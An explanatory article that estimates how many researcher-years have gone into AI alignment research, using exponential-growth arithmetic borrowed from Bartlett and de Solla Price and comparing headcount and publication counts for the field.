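# Cumulative research effort in a growing AI alignment workforce

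## What is a researcher-year, and how do researcher-years add up in a growing field?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces this concern, which is older than the field, to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. He warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The UK government, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), describes the work as steering advanced systems so that they act reliably and without harmful or unintended behaviour. The research includes training methods, ways of checking what a trained model does, and a smaller amount of theory about systems more capable than any that exist. Researchers disagree about what counts as alignment research.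 The forum post *PSA*, from June 2026, excludes most tests of AI capabilities and most work on containing untrustworthy systems, but several people who replied to it would define the field much more broadly.

People ask how long this research will take because AI systems are becoming more capable in the meantime. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that capabilities, deployment and revenues are rising faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, raises the possibility in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said in a UK government press release that progress is "not happening fast enough". Some researchers think very little time is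 left. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he also gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping such a system under control.

Whether alignment research finishes in time depends on when very capable AI arrives and when the research is complete. Cumulative research effort affects the second date. If solving alignment takes a fixed amount of work, and the number of people doing it grows by a steady percentage each year, simple arithmetic gives the date they will finish. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum essay, takes this approach. It estimates the work in person-years, compares it with the effort that went into steam engine safety and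 the Apollo programme, and discusses whether the field will be done in time. The inputs are rough estimates, so the date is also rough, however precise it looks.

Alignment work may also never be "done". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, and that safety needs continuous adaptation. If so, "the total" has to mean the work needed to reach some agreed standard, with maintenance continuing afterward. The calculations still work with that definition, but someone has to choose the standard.

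### The units of research effort

A researcher-year is one person doing research full time for one year. Two people who each spend half their working time on research for a year also add up to one researcher-year, as does a professor who spends a quarter of their working time on alignment for four years.

Statisticians measure part-time work in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time people count as one. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, which takes its definitions from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the manual governments use for research statistics, calculates FTE by dividing the hours a person or group actually spent on research and development during a year by the hours conventionally worked in that year. It defines researchers as professionals who conceive or create new knowledge. The Frascati Manual defines technicians and supporting staff separately, and it distinguishes FTE from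 "headcount", which in official statistics means the number of persons. Because the number of persons matters little when adding up effort, headcount (N) here means the number of full-time-equivalent researchers at a given moment. A field with 600 full-time researchers and 800 half-time ones employs 1,400 people and has a headcount of 1,000.

Deciding whom to include still takes judgement. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* counts anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on AI safety, weighted by the fraction they spend, and leaves out people who contribute only incidentally. Counting only full-time safety researchers would give a smaller headcount.

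A researcher-year measures time spent on research, regardless of the results, so a year that ends in a discovery and a year that ends in a dead end each add one to the total. Some writers in the field want a finer unit, such as the "quality-adjusted researcher-years" mentioned in the forum post *two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment*. The plain unit can be added up because it treats all years as equal, which is a strong assumption.

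Headcount relates to effort as speed relates to distance. A field of 1,000 researchers does 1,000 researcher-years of work in a year, or about 83 in a month. Cumulative effort (S) is the total number of researcher-years worked up to a given date. The effort target (E) is the number of researcher-years still needed. The fraction done (f) is cumulative effort so far divided by the total the problem needs, or f = S/(S + E). A field that has done 5,000 researcher-years of work and needs 10,000 more is one third done. The completion date (T) is the number of years from now until the field reaches the effort target.

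If headcount never changed, T would equal the remaining researcher-years divided by the number of researchers. A thousand researchers with 10,000 researcher-years to go would need ten years. Growth complicates the calculation because researcher-years accumulate faster as headcount rises.

### From growth rate to completion date

If a field has N0 researchers now and its headcount grows at a fixed annual rate r, it will have N0·(1 + r)^t researchers after t years. This is exponential growth. At 20% a year, 1,000 researchers become 1,200 after one year, 1,440 after two, and 1,728 after three. The yearly additions get larger (200, 240, 288) even though the percentage stays the same.

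Real fields hire all year round, and a smooth curve is easier to sum than a staircase. The usual device is to rewrite the growth factor as a power of e, the base of natural logarithms, which is about 2.718. Define the continuous growth rate k as the natural logarithm of 1 + r. Then e^k equals 1 + r, and headcount at any time t is

N(t) = N0·e^(kt)

This curve matches the yearly figures at every anniversary and also gives values for the months between. For r = 20%, k is 0.182, so a field that grows continuously at a rate of 18.2% a year is 20% larger at the end of the year. The continuous rate is lower because growth compounds within the year. People who join in spring are already part of the base from which the field grows in autumn.

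Headcount doubles when e^(kt) = 2, so the doubling time is t = ln 2/k. At 20% annual growth, k is 0.182 and the doubling time is 0.693/0.182, or 3.8 years, whatever the field's size.

Next comes the effort. Over a short interval dt, too short for headcount to change noticeably, the field does N(t)·dt researcher-years of work. On a graph of headcount against time this is a thin vertical strip, and the effort between now and time T is the whole area under the curve. Adding up the strips is an integral:

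effort added by time T = ∫ N0·e^(kt) dt, from 0 to T = (N0/k)·(e^(kT) − 1)

The last step uses the fact that the slope of e^(kt) is k·e^(kt), so e^(kt)/k has slope e^(kt). Subtracting the value of e^(kt)/k at 0, which is 1/k, from its value at T gives the bracket.

In this result, N0·e^(kT) is the headcount at time T, so the effort added equals the rise in headcount divided by k. If the field grows 20% a year, each additional researcher in the headcount corresponds to about five and a half researcher-years of work over the same period.

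To find the completion date, set the effort added equal to the target and solve for T:

(N0/k)·(e^(kT) − 1) = E

e^(kT) = 1 + kE/N0

T = (1/k)·ln(1 + kE/N0)

The formula depends on the target and the headcount only through the ratio E/N0, which is the number of years the work would take if nobody else joined. A field of 500 people that needs 5,000 researcher-years will therefore take as long as a field of 1,000 that needs 10,000, provided both grow at the same rate. As k falls towards zero, T approaches E/N0, so flat headcount is the limiting case.

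If a field is shrinking, k is negative and the formula can fail to give a date. For example, if a field of 1,000 researchers shrank by 5% a year, k would be −0.051 and the field's total future work would be N0/0.051, or about 19,500 researcher-years. The field would reach a target of 10,000 researcher-years after 14 years. It would never reach a target of 100,000, for which the formula would require the logarithm of a negative number.

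### Bartlett's expiration time

The formula comes from the study of natural resources. Albert Bartlett (1978), a physicist at the University of Colorado at Boulder, derived it in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* to find out how long a finite stock of fuel lasts when people burn more of it every year. He called the answer the exponential expiration time. He followed the same steps, starting with a rate of use that grows exponentially, taking the area under its curve as the total used, and finding when that total equals the stock.

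| Quantity | Alignment research | Bartlett's finite resource |
|---|---|---|
| Rate now | Headcount, N0 (researchers) | Consumption, r0 (tons a year) |
| Growth of the rate | k | k |
| Total to reach | Effort target, E (researcher-years) | Size of the resource, R (tons) |
| Time taken | Completion date, T | Exponential expiration time, Te |

Bartlett's equation, Te = (1/k)·ln(kR/r0 + 1), is the completion-date formula with the stock of oil in place of the effort target. Growth in consumption makes the oil run out sooner, and growth in headcount likewise completes the research sooner, though in that case the earlier date is welcome.

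Others published the equation before Bartlett. Twenty years after publishing it, Bartlett acknowledged that R. T. Robiscoe had printed it in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1973. It also appeared in 1972 in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, a study of how long the world economy could keep expanding. For each mineral, that book gives a "static index", the years that known reserves would last at current use, and an "exponential index", the years they would last if use kept growing. For chromium, the static index was about 420 years, and the exponential index was 95 years with consumption growing at 2.6% a year.

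Results like this surprise even people who work with exponentials for a living. When Bartlett first calculated how long American coal would last at one particular growth rate, the calculator showed 44 years. Bartlett suspected a typing error, then a faulty calculator, but got 44 years again by hand with a table of logarithms. Bartlett was later irritated that business and political leaders advocated growth while quoting how long a resource would last "at present rates of consumption". Anyone who divides an effort target by today's headcount in a growing field makes the same mistake, except that the error is pessimistic rather than optimistic, because the estimated date is too late.

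Two of Bartlett's conventions need care. The first is that he put the percentage growth rate straight into the formula as k. For 10% growth he used k = 0.10, but the exact value for a quantity that ends each year 10% larger is 0.095. The difference hardly matters at the few per cent a year typical of fuel consumption. At 20% a year, starting from a headcount of 1,000, the shortcut gives 5.5 years to reach 10,000 researcher-years, when the exact answer is 5.7. For 100,000 researcher-years, its answer is a year too short.

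The other is the assumption of constant growth to the very end. In Bartlett's model, consumption grows at the same percentage rate until the last ton is gone, then drops to zero. No real industry behaves like that, and Bartlett warned that expiration times are first-order estimates of what steady growth would imply and "not predictions of the future". The Club of Rome study also included a fuller model in which chromium became more expensive as the good ore ran out and buyers turned to other metals. In that model, reserves lasted about 125 years, longer than under constant growth but much shorter than under constant use. A completion date for alignment research likewise depends on the growth rate staying constant.

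### A field of 1,000 researchers growing 20% a year

The standard example for the formula is an imaginary field of 1,000 researchers whose headcount grows by 20% a year. The 1,000 is a round number chosen for convenience, and the 20% is close to the growth rate that *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses for the real field. The real field's true headcount and growth rate are separate empirical questions. The two targets below are also illustrative, and nobody knows the real target.

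| Effort target, E | Time with flat headcount | Time at 20% growth | Headcount at completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 researcher-years | 10 years | 5.7 years | about 2,820 |
| 100,000 researcher-years | 100 years | 16.2 years | about 19,230 |

For the smaller target, kE/N0 is 0.182 × 10,000/1,000, or 1.82. Adding 1 gives 2.82, whose natural logarithm is 1.038, and dividing that by 0.182 gives 5.7 years. For the larger target, kE/N0 is 18.2. Adding 1 gives 19.2, whose natural logarithm is 2.957, and dividing that by 0.182 gives 16.2 years.

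Growth saves a little over four years on the first target and almost 84 on the second. With flat headcount, every 1,000 researcher-years takes a year, so a target ten times as large takes ten times as long. In the growing field, each 1,000 takes less time than the last. The first 1,000 take about eleven months. By the sixteenth anniversary, the field has some 18,500 researchers, who complete 1,000 researcher-years in about 20 days.

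The last column shows how much the field must grow to achieve this saving. To reach 100,000 researcher-years in 16.2 years, it has to become more than nineteen times its present size, without one slow year. A century of work by 1,000 people and sixteen years of work by a workforce growing to about 19,000 come to the same number of researcher-years, but the formula does not treat them as equal in any other way.

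Readers who distrust the logarithm can check the first figure by adding up headcounts, one year at a time.

| Year | Headcount at start of year | Total effort, counting by the year | Total effort, counting continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,097 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 2,200 | 2,413 |
| 3 | 1,440 | 3,640 | 3,993 |
| 4 | 1,728 | 5,368 | 5,888 |
| 5 | 2,074 | 7,442 | 8,163 |
| 6 | 2,488 | 9,930 | 10,893 |

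Counted year by year, the field's total is 9,930 researcher-years at the end of year six and passes 10,000 about a week later. Reaching 10,000 takes 6.0 years by this count, compared with 5.7 by the formula.

The two counts differ by about four months because they treat new researchers differently. The yearly count assumes that headcount stays at 1,000 until the last day of the first year, when 200 people join at once, so it excludes any work they did before then. The continuous count assumes that they join gradually and includes their work from the moment they join, which adds 97 researcher-years in the first year and the same 9.7% in every later year. If each year's recruits all started on the first day of the year instead of the last, the date would be earlier, at about 5.4 years. A field that hires steadily falls between these two extremes, near the continuous figure.

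At 20% growth, this gap never grows much beyond half a year, however large the target. For 100,000 researcher-years, the yearly count gives 16.7 years and the formula gives 16.2. Raising the target from 10,000 to 100,000 researcher-years shifts the date by more than ten years, so the choice of target matters far more than the counting method.

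## Why has most of the work in a growing field been done recently?

The completion-date formula runs forward from today, but the rule behind it, that effort equals the rise in headcount divided by k, also applies to the past. If headcount has climbed to N0 from practically nothing, the rise is N0 itself, and the field's cumulative effort so far is

S = N0/k

For the standard example, this comes to 1,000/0.182, or about 5,500 researcher-years. Today's 1,000 people could match all of the field's past effort in about five and a half years.

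When headcount grows at a constant rate, cumulative effort is always the same multiple of headcount, so the two grow at the same rate. If headcount grows by 20% in a year, cumulative effort also grows by 20%. Anyone who knows today's headcount and the growth rate can therefore estimate the total past effort without records of who worked when, provided that growth was steady.

The formula assumes that the field has always been growing, which is never true, but the error is small if the field started small. At 20% growth a year, the field of 1,000 would have had a single researcher 38 years ago, and the formula adds only 5.5 researcher-years for all the time before that. The error is larger for a field that started with 100 people. Its headcount has risen by only 900, so its cumulative effort is about 4,900 researcher-years, a tenth less than the formula gives.

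### The share of work in recent years

Headcount w years ago was N0/(1 + r)^w. By the same rule, cumulative effort at that time was N0/(1 + r)^w divided by k. Dividing this by today's total gives the share of all work that is more than w years old, (1 + r)^(−w). The rest is recent:

share of all effort in the last w years = 1 − (1 + r)^(−w)

At 20% annual growth, the total amount of work done in a field grows by a factor of 1.2 cubed, or 1.728, over three years. The work done before those three years is therefore 1/1.728, or 58%, of the total, and the other 42% was done in the last three years.

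| Annual growth | Doubling time | Last year | Last 3 years | Last 5 years | Last 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 9% | 25% | 38% | 61% |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 17% | 42% | 60% | 84% |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 33% | 70% | 87% | 98% |
| 100% | 1 year | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

If a field grows 50% a year, someone who joined five years ago has been present for 87% of all the work ever done in it.

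Half of all the work always falls within the last doubling time. Cumulative effort doubles when headcount does, so the field will do as much work in the next doubling time as in its entire past. In the standard example, that is another 5,500 researcher-years in the next 3.8 years. A field halfway to its target will reach it in one more doubling time, however long the first half took. If the standard field began with one person, the first half took 38 years.

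Bartlett taught this with the legend of the chessboard, in which a king must place one grain of wheat on the first square and double the number on each square after it. In his essay, available from Negative Population Growth, he points out that the sixth square takes 32 grains, while the first five hold 31 in total. Each square needs one more grain than all the earlier squares together. The extra grain is needed because the doubling starts with a single grain. If the doubling had gone back forever, half a grain would have come before the first, a quarter before that, and so on, and these fractions add up to one. *Albert Bartlett and Implications of Exponential Growth*, an abstract from a physics meeting, lists the equivalent fact about fuel among the points he stressed, which is that people use about as much of a resource in one doubling time as in all of history before it.

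### De Solla Price's remark about living scientists

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, made this property of growth famous. At the start of *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he wrote that 80 to 90 per cent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive then. In the same passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*, he added that a young scientist looking back at the end of a normal career would find that 80 to 90 per cent of all scientific work had taken place during it. By 1986, people had quoted the line so often that Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield, in their foreword to de Solla Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, thought new readers might suspect him of borrowing it.

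The figure follows from a doubling time and the length of a career. De Solla Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, put the doubling time of scientific literature and manpower at 10 to 15 years, over nearly three centuries. If the doubling time is 15 years, a 45-year career spans three doublings, so one eighth of all work to date was done before the career began and seven eighths, or 87.5%, during it. This is the recent-share formula with growth of 4.7% a year and w = 45. The same share applies to people, because in steady growth the number of scientists entering each year rises at the same rate as headcount. If those who entered in the last 45 years are alive and the rest are dead, 87.5% of all scientists who have ever lived are alive. For a 45-year career, the share is 90% if the doubling time is 13.5 years and 80% if it is 19.4 years.

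This calculation doesn't depend on the date. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted in June 1963 that if the doubling time had stayed constant, most scientists and most scientific work had been recent "from the beginning". De Solla Price's remark that most science was recent was as true in 1700 and 1900 as when he made it. It was not evidence that the 1960s were unusual, so he looked for what had changed in other evidence, including signs that growth was about to slow.

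The remark depends on growth having been steady for the whole past, as the human population shows. Fewer than 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive today. World population has grown by about 0.8% a year since the mid-1700s, and if it had always grown at that rate, the formula would give 43% for a lifespan of 70 years. The actual share is much lower because population hardly grew for most of history, and the people born during that time outnumber the living many times over.

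In *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* (2015), Gastfriend checked whether the remark in his title still held. He found that the number of doctorates awarded each year in the United States, Britain, Australia, India and China had doubled about every 18 years since 1961. American growth levelled off after 1971, but China's began to make up for it in the 1980s. Assuming that scientists receive their doctorates at 27 and die at 80, he counted everyone who graduated from 1959 onwards as still alive, and they made up 90% of the total.

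This check is rough because American figures went back to 1900, but those for most of the other countries began in 1999, and Gastfriend filled in the earlier years by drawing a straight line back to each country's first doctorate. He also left out every scientist before 1900. With an 18-year doubling time and a 53-year window, the formula gives 87%. Leaving out the years before 1900 explains about one point of the three-point difference from his figure, and uneven growth probably explains the rest. Wang and Barabási (2021) still give the range as 80 to 90% in *Big Science*, and say that the scientific literature doubles every 12 years.

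In de Solla Price's example, science doubles in size three times over a scientist's whole career. A field growing 20% a year doubles three times in 11.4 years, and one growing 50% a year does so in just over five.

### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

The recent-share formula can be compared with a count of AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. For the count, made in 2026, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019 into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It found 2,328 safety papers, sorted them into 17 subjects, and scored each paper on how central safety was to it.

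| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Change in safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | +189% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | +19% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | +55% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | +110% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | +266% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | +101% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | incomplete |

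About 91% of these papers (2,113 of them) date from 2024 or later. Adding the papers from NeurIPS 2026 can only raise that share.

The comparison with the formula is fairer if it stops at 2025, the last complete year. From 2019 to 2025, the number of safety papers rose by an average of 109% a year. At that rate, the formula places 89% of all papers in the last three years, compared with 91% in the count for 2023 to 2025. The rule for cumulative totals also comes close. For yearly figures, N0/k becomes the latest year's number multiplied by (1 + r)/r, where r is the yearly growth rate. This gives about 1,430 papers by the end of 2025, compared with 1,329 in the count.

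But the growth was far from steady. Growth at a constant rate from 9 papers in 2019 to 744 in 2025 would have given 171 in 2023, but there were only 101. The number of papers grew by an average of 83% a year up to 2023, then jumped to 370 in 2024. That was 3.7 times the 2023 number and twice what the earlier trend would have produced. The timing fits a surge of interest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, since research takes a year or so to reach a conference, but the counts alone don't confirm the cause. Over a short window, the formula doesn't capture this jump. It puts 77% of the papers up to 2025 in the last two years, but the true share is 84%.

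These figures don't show that the number of alignment researchers doubles every year. The conferences accepted 29% more papers a year on average between 2019 and 2025, so the number of safety papers would have grown at that rate even if their share had stayed the same. Many of the new authors also come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The compilers searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 but in only 150 of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026. They estimate that the search missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Even so, most of the growth seems to come from machine-learning researchers who have taken up a safety topic, perhaps for one paper, which may represent a few months of someone's time.

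The conference count also excludes rejected submissions and the workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts in which much safety research appears. If safety researchers have moved from blog posts to conferences over these years, the count overstates the growth in research. The model had only titles and abstracts to work from, and the boundary between safety and related areas, such as research on truthfulness, is unclear. It may have missed early papers written before today's vocabulary settled, which would make the count for those years too low.

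"Safety" here is also broader than alignment. The largest subject is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, with 657 papers, followed by training methods for alignment with 457. Another 298 papers are on adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail. Robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, so excluding it would probably make the recent share even higher.

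The count is good evidence that most safety papers at these conferences are very recent. It is weaker evidence about researcher-years, because nobody knows how many went into each paper or how much work never reached a conference.

### Early work and its influence

A small share of the effort can have much of the influence. Wiener's 1960 warning adds almost nothing to the total number of researcher-years, but people still trace the field's central concern to it.

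Science in general shows a similar gap between quantity and importance. De Solla Price estimated that in a country with a million publishing scientists, about 1,000 would write half of the literature and probably 70 to 80 per cent of what mattered. Very good work also seems to grow more slowly than the rest. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, de Solla Price's figures implied that it doubled only every 20 years. At that rate, 79% of very good work would have been done within the span of a 45-year career, compared with 87.5% of all work if the total doubles every 15 years.

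Older papers have a larger share of citations than their share of all papers. De Solla Price found that the average paper receives about one citation a year, every year after it appears. As a paper ages, each new paper is less likely to cite it, but there are more new papers, and the two effects roughly cancel. If this pattern held exactly in a steadily growing field, papers older than one doubling time would make up half of all papers but would have received about 85% of all citations, whatever the growth rate. Much of that lead comes from having been available for longer. He also found that researchers tend to cite work from the last few years, which reduces the lead. Citations are a crude measure of influence.

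De Solla Price's own book is an example of early work that lasted. It appeared in 1963, when the quantitative study of science barely existed as a field. References to a scientific paper or book usually peak two to five years after publication, but Merton and Garfield report in their foreword that references to this one rose for a dozen years and then stayed near their peak for another decade. By then, some 725 articles in journals from about 80 disciplines and specialties had cited it.

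## How many people work on alignment, how fast is the number growing, and how much have they done?

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so a headcount has to start from a list someone has compiled. Several later estimates depend on the lists of Stephen McAleese, who published counts of the field on internet forums in 2022 and 2025. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses his growth rate, and its author found no better single source for the number of dedicated researchers.

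In 2022, McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and another 100 on non-technical work such as governance and policy. By September 2025, his estimates were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical, or 1,100 in all. An exponential curve with growth of 21% a year fitted the technical figures best. If that growth continued, the technical field had about 760 people by December 2026.

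The non-technical figures fitted a straight line, which McAleese describes as growth of roughly 30% a year. But a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the total rises. Most people in this group do no alignment research. The group's largest employers on the list are the European AI Office, a regulator, with an estimated 50 people, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, with 40. The technical count is therefore the better starting point for adding up researcher-years of alignment work.

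### How McAleese made the count

McAleese looked for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. For each organisation, he looked at the team page on its website, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of people working on safety. The technical list has 70 entries. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic and the research group Apart Research with 40 each, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, with 31, and Google DeepMind with 30.

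The list gives only present staff numbers, so McAleese assumed that every organisation had always had as many staff as it did in 2025. In his model, DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company started. A reader who had worked in the field in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing such research anywhere at the time, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

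This assumption also makes growth look slower than it was. If staff numbers never change, the field can grow only when new organisations appear, and all the hiring at existing ones vanishes from the record. In 2022, McAleese had used a different rule, in which each organisation starts with almost nobody and grows in a straight line to its present size. The two rules give very different histories when applied to the 2025 list:

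| Assumption about past staff | Technical FTEs in 2016 | Average growth, 2016 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the 2025 level | about 108 | 21% a year |
| Straight-line growth from one person | about 34 | 38% a year |

The straight-line rule errs in the opposite direction. As McAleese points out, some organisations hire quickly and then stop, and for those the rule underestimates headcount in the middle years and overestimates later growth. The true growth rate is probably between 21% and 38%.

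One reader thought the curve was already flattening in 2025. McAleese replied that more than three months of the year remained, so some new organisations were missing. The constant-staff rule probably also flattens the curve, because it credits an organisation's whole staff to its founding year, and young organisations are mostly small. Organisations that started in 2023 account for 136 people on the list, those from 2024 for 83, and those from 2025 for 24. If the 2024 group doubles in size by 2027, a new version of the list will show faster growth in 2024.

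McAleese's 2022 model gives a partial check on his method. It predicted that the number of technical researchers would grow by 28% a year and reach 484 in 2025. He counted 604 in one version of the 2025 list and 620 in another, so the prediction was about a fifth too low. But the 2022 list had 20 technical organisations, and the 2025 list has 39 that already existed by 2022, so at least part of the shortfall comes from groups that McAleese had not found in 2022.

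The same problem affects the simplest estimate of growth, 26% a year, which comes from comparing 300 people in 2022 with 600 in 2025. The 2022 figure included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees, whom McAleese found by going through everyone who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a research website. The 2025 count has no such category. Without those 80 people, the number rose from 220 to 600, or 40% a year, but this overstates growth to the extent that the 2025 list is more complete than the 2022 one.

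### People missing from the list

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics who do safety research without calling it that or belonging to a safety group. The researcher also said that the list omitted Chinese institutes, including some with "safety" in their name, and that it gave 10 technical researchers for the Center, which had about 18.

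McAleese agreed that his count omits people who split their time between new alignment methods and ordinary work on language models, and said he might add a category for them. He had already written, in a comment on the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that he suspected academic safety work was growing faster than the new organisations, in which case the total could be much higher.

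Readers also questioned the figures for the big AI companies. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, and another was surprised that the figure for Anthropic was so small. McAleese replied that he had based the figures on the teams' research agendas and publications, and had counted only groups working full time on safety or interpretability. He conceded that including staff who sometimes work on safety could raise the total considerably.

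Some of the list's errors are overcounts. It includes 25 non-technical staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought that only about a quarter of its research concerned the risks of very advanced AI. Apart Research appeared twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and McAleese said he would remove the duplicate. The list also undercounts the Future of Life Institute, giving it 10 staff, while the institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) puts its full-time staff at more than 35.

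The most worrying objection was that McAleese's model may undercount researchers. The 2022 version counted fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 the model counted more than 100 for the same year. A reader suggested that each new version adds people who had been working unnoticed for years, so the true number for 2025 might be 50 to 100% higher than the current list, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

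McAleese attributed the revision to including more organisations and switching to the constant-staff rule. The rule explains most of the change for 2016, since applying it to the same list raises the figure from 34 to 108. The near-doubling in the number of organisations known to have existed by 2022 still supports the reader's suspicion. Listing everyone by hand is also getting harder. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of research in the field, has roughly 800 links, and its compilers could spend only about two hours on each entry.

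### How the definition changes the total

Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gives a much larger figure for the companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI.

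McAleese's technical list has only 85 people at these companies, 15 of them at OpenAI. Six months of hiring can't explain a gap that large. As Mentat points out, the column left "safety" undefined, and the word can cover alignment research, trying to make models misbehave, moderating harmful use, and policy. Only the first clearly adds to alignment researcher-years. Mentat also got the figures second-hand, so they are better evidence of how much the definition matters than of any team's size.

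A narrower definition, such as the one in the forum post *PSA*, lowers the total. On McAleese's list, the groups classed under evaluations, AI security, AI control and forecasting have about 137 people. Excluding them leaves about 480. This estimate is rough, because evaluation groups may also do alignment research.

At the high end, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand" people work on major AI risks, counting researchers in companies and universities, according to the reference page *Safety Research & Resources*.

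| Who is included | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Technical staff on McAleese's list, without evaluations, security, control and forecasting | 480 |
| All technical staff on the list | 600 |
| The same, with Olson's figure for the four companies | 890 |
| Technical and non-technical staff on the list | 1,100 |
| Everyone working on major AI risks, including in companies and universities | several thousand |

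The standard example's figure of 1,000 people falls within this range. It is a reasonable estimate of the size of the technical field if McAleese missed a third to a half of it, but too high if his list was complete.

### Publications as a second measure

Counting published papers provides a check that doesn't rely on a list of organisations. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), at Georgetown University, trained a machine-learning model to identify safety research in a database of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output grew 312% over the period, which is about 33% a year.

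ETO's earlier release, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 and a rise of 315%, which is almost the same growth rate. Steady growth of 33% a year would have raised the six-year total from 30,000 to 40,000 when the window moved forward a year. The later release found about 5,000 more than that, which is consistent with the unusually large jump ETO saw in 2023, although changes to the database may account for some of the difference.

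McAleese's 600 people clearly did not write all these articles. If growth was steady, about 13,600 appeared in 2023, so each person would have had to write 23 that year, with no two of them working on the same paper. ETO uses a deliberately broad definition, and the prominent topics in its first release included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from). ETO's model also sometimes includes irrelevant papers, and it misses articles published only in Chinese and all research that companies keep private.

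The growth rate is also hard to interpret. Safety made up about 2% of all AI research in both releases, so the number of safety articles grew about as fast as the number of AI articles overall. That growth could come from more safety researchers, more papers per researcher, or more people elsewhere in AI writing the occasional paper that mentions safety.

| What is growing | Period | Growth a year |
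|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, constant-staff rule | 2010 to 2025 | 21% |
| Technical FTEs, McAleese's two counts | 2022 to 2025 | 26% |
| Technical FTEs, straight-line rule | 2016 to 2025 | 38% |
| Safety articles, ETO | 2018 to 2023 | 33% |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 2019 to 2025 | 109% |

The growth rate for conference papers is an outlier because many of their authors seem to have come to safety from other parts of machine learning. The other rates range from 21% to 38%, so the standard example's 20% is cautious. People who write about the field agree on "about 20%", but their agreement adds little support because they share a source. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* takes its 20% from McAleese, and also quotes a 25% estimate made on the same basis by Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme.

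### How much work the field has done

Nobody has recorded how many person-years have gone into alignment. The most detailed published estimate, in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, is 3,600 to 27,000 person-years since 2001, with a middle value near 10,000. These numbers come from prompting versions of Claude and ChatGPT for Fermi estimates, which are rough figures built by multiplying a few guessed quantities. Most of the prompts used the essay's wider criteria, which include part-time contributors in universities, companies and government.

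| Chatbot | Who and what it was to use | Estimate, in person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | McAleese's narrower criteria | 5,000 to 7,500 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Wider criteria, mainly McAleese's data | 3,500 to 7,900 |
| Claude 4.6 | Wider criteria, mainly McAleese's data | 3,800 to 12,600 |
| Claude Opus, first try | Wider criteria, with web research | 4,500 to 12,000 |
| Claude Opus, second try | Wider criteria, with web research | 5,300 to 8,700 |
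| ChatGPT, first try | Wider criteria, with web research | 9,000 to 23,000 |
| ChatGPT, second try | Wider criteria, with web research | 12,000 to 26,000 |

The author then took the lowest minimum and the highest maximum for the wider criteria. They added 100 person-years to the minimum and 1,200 to the maximum for research into how language models learn, reasoning that safety work on the models depends on it. The middle value is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range (the square root of their product).

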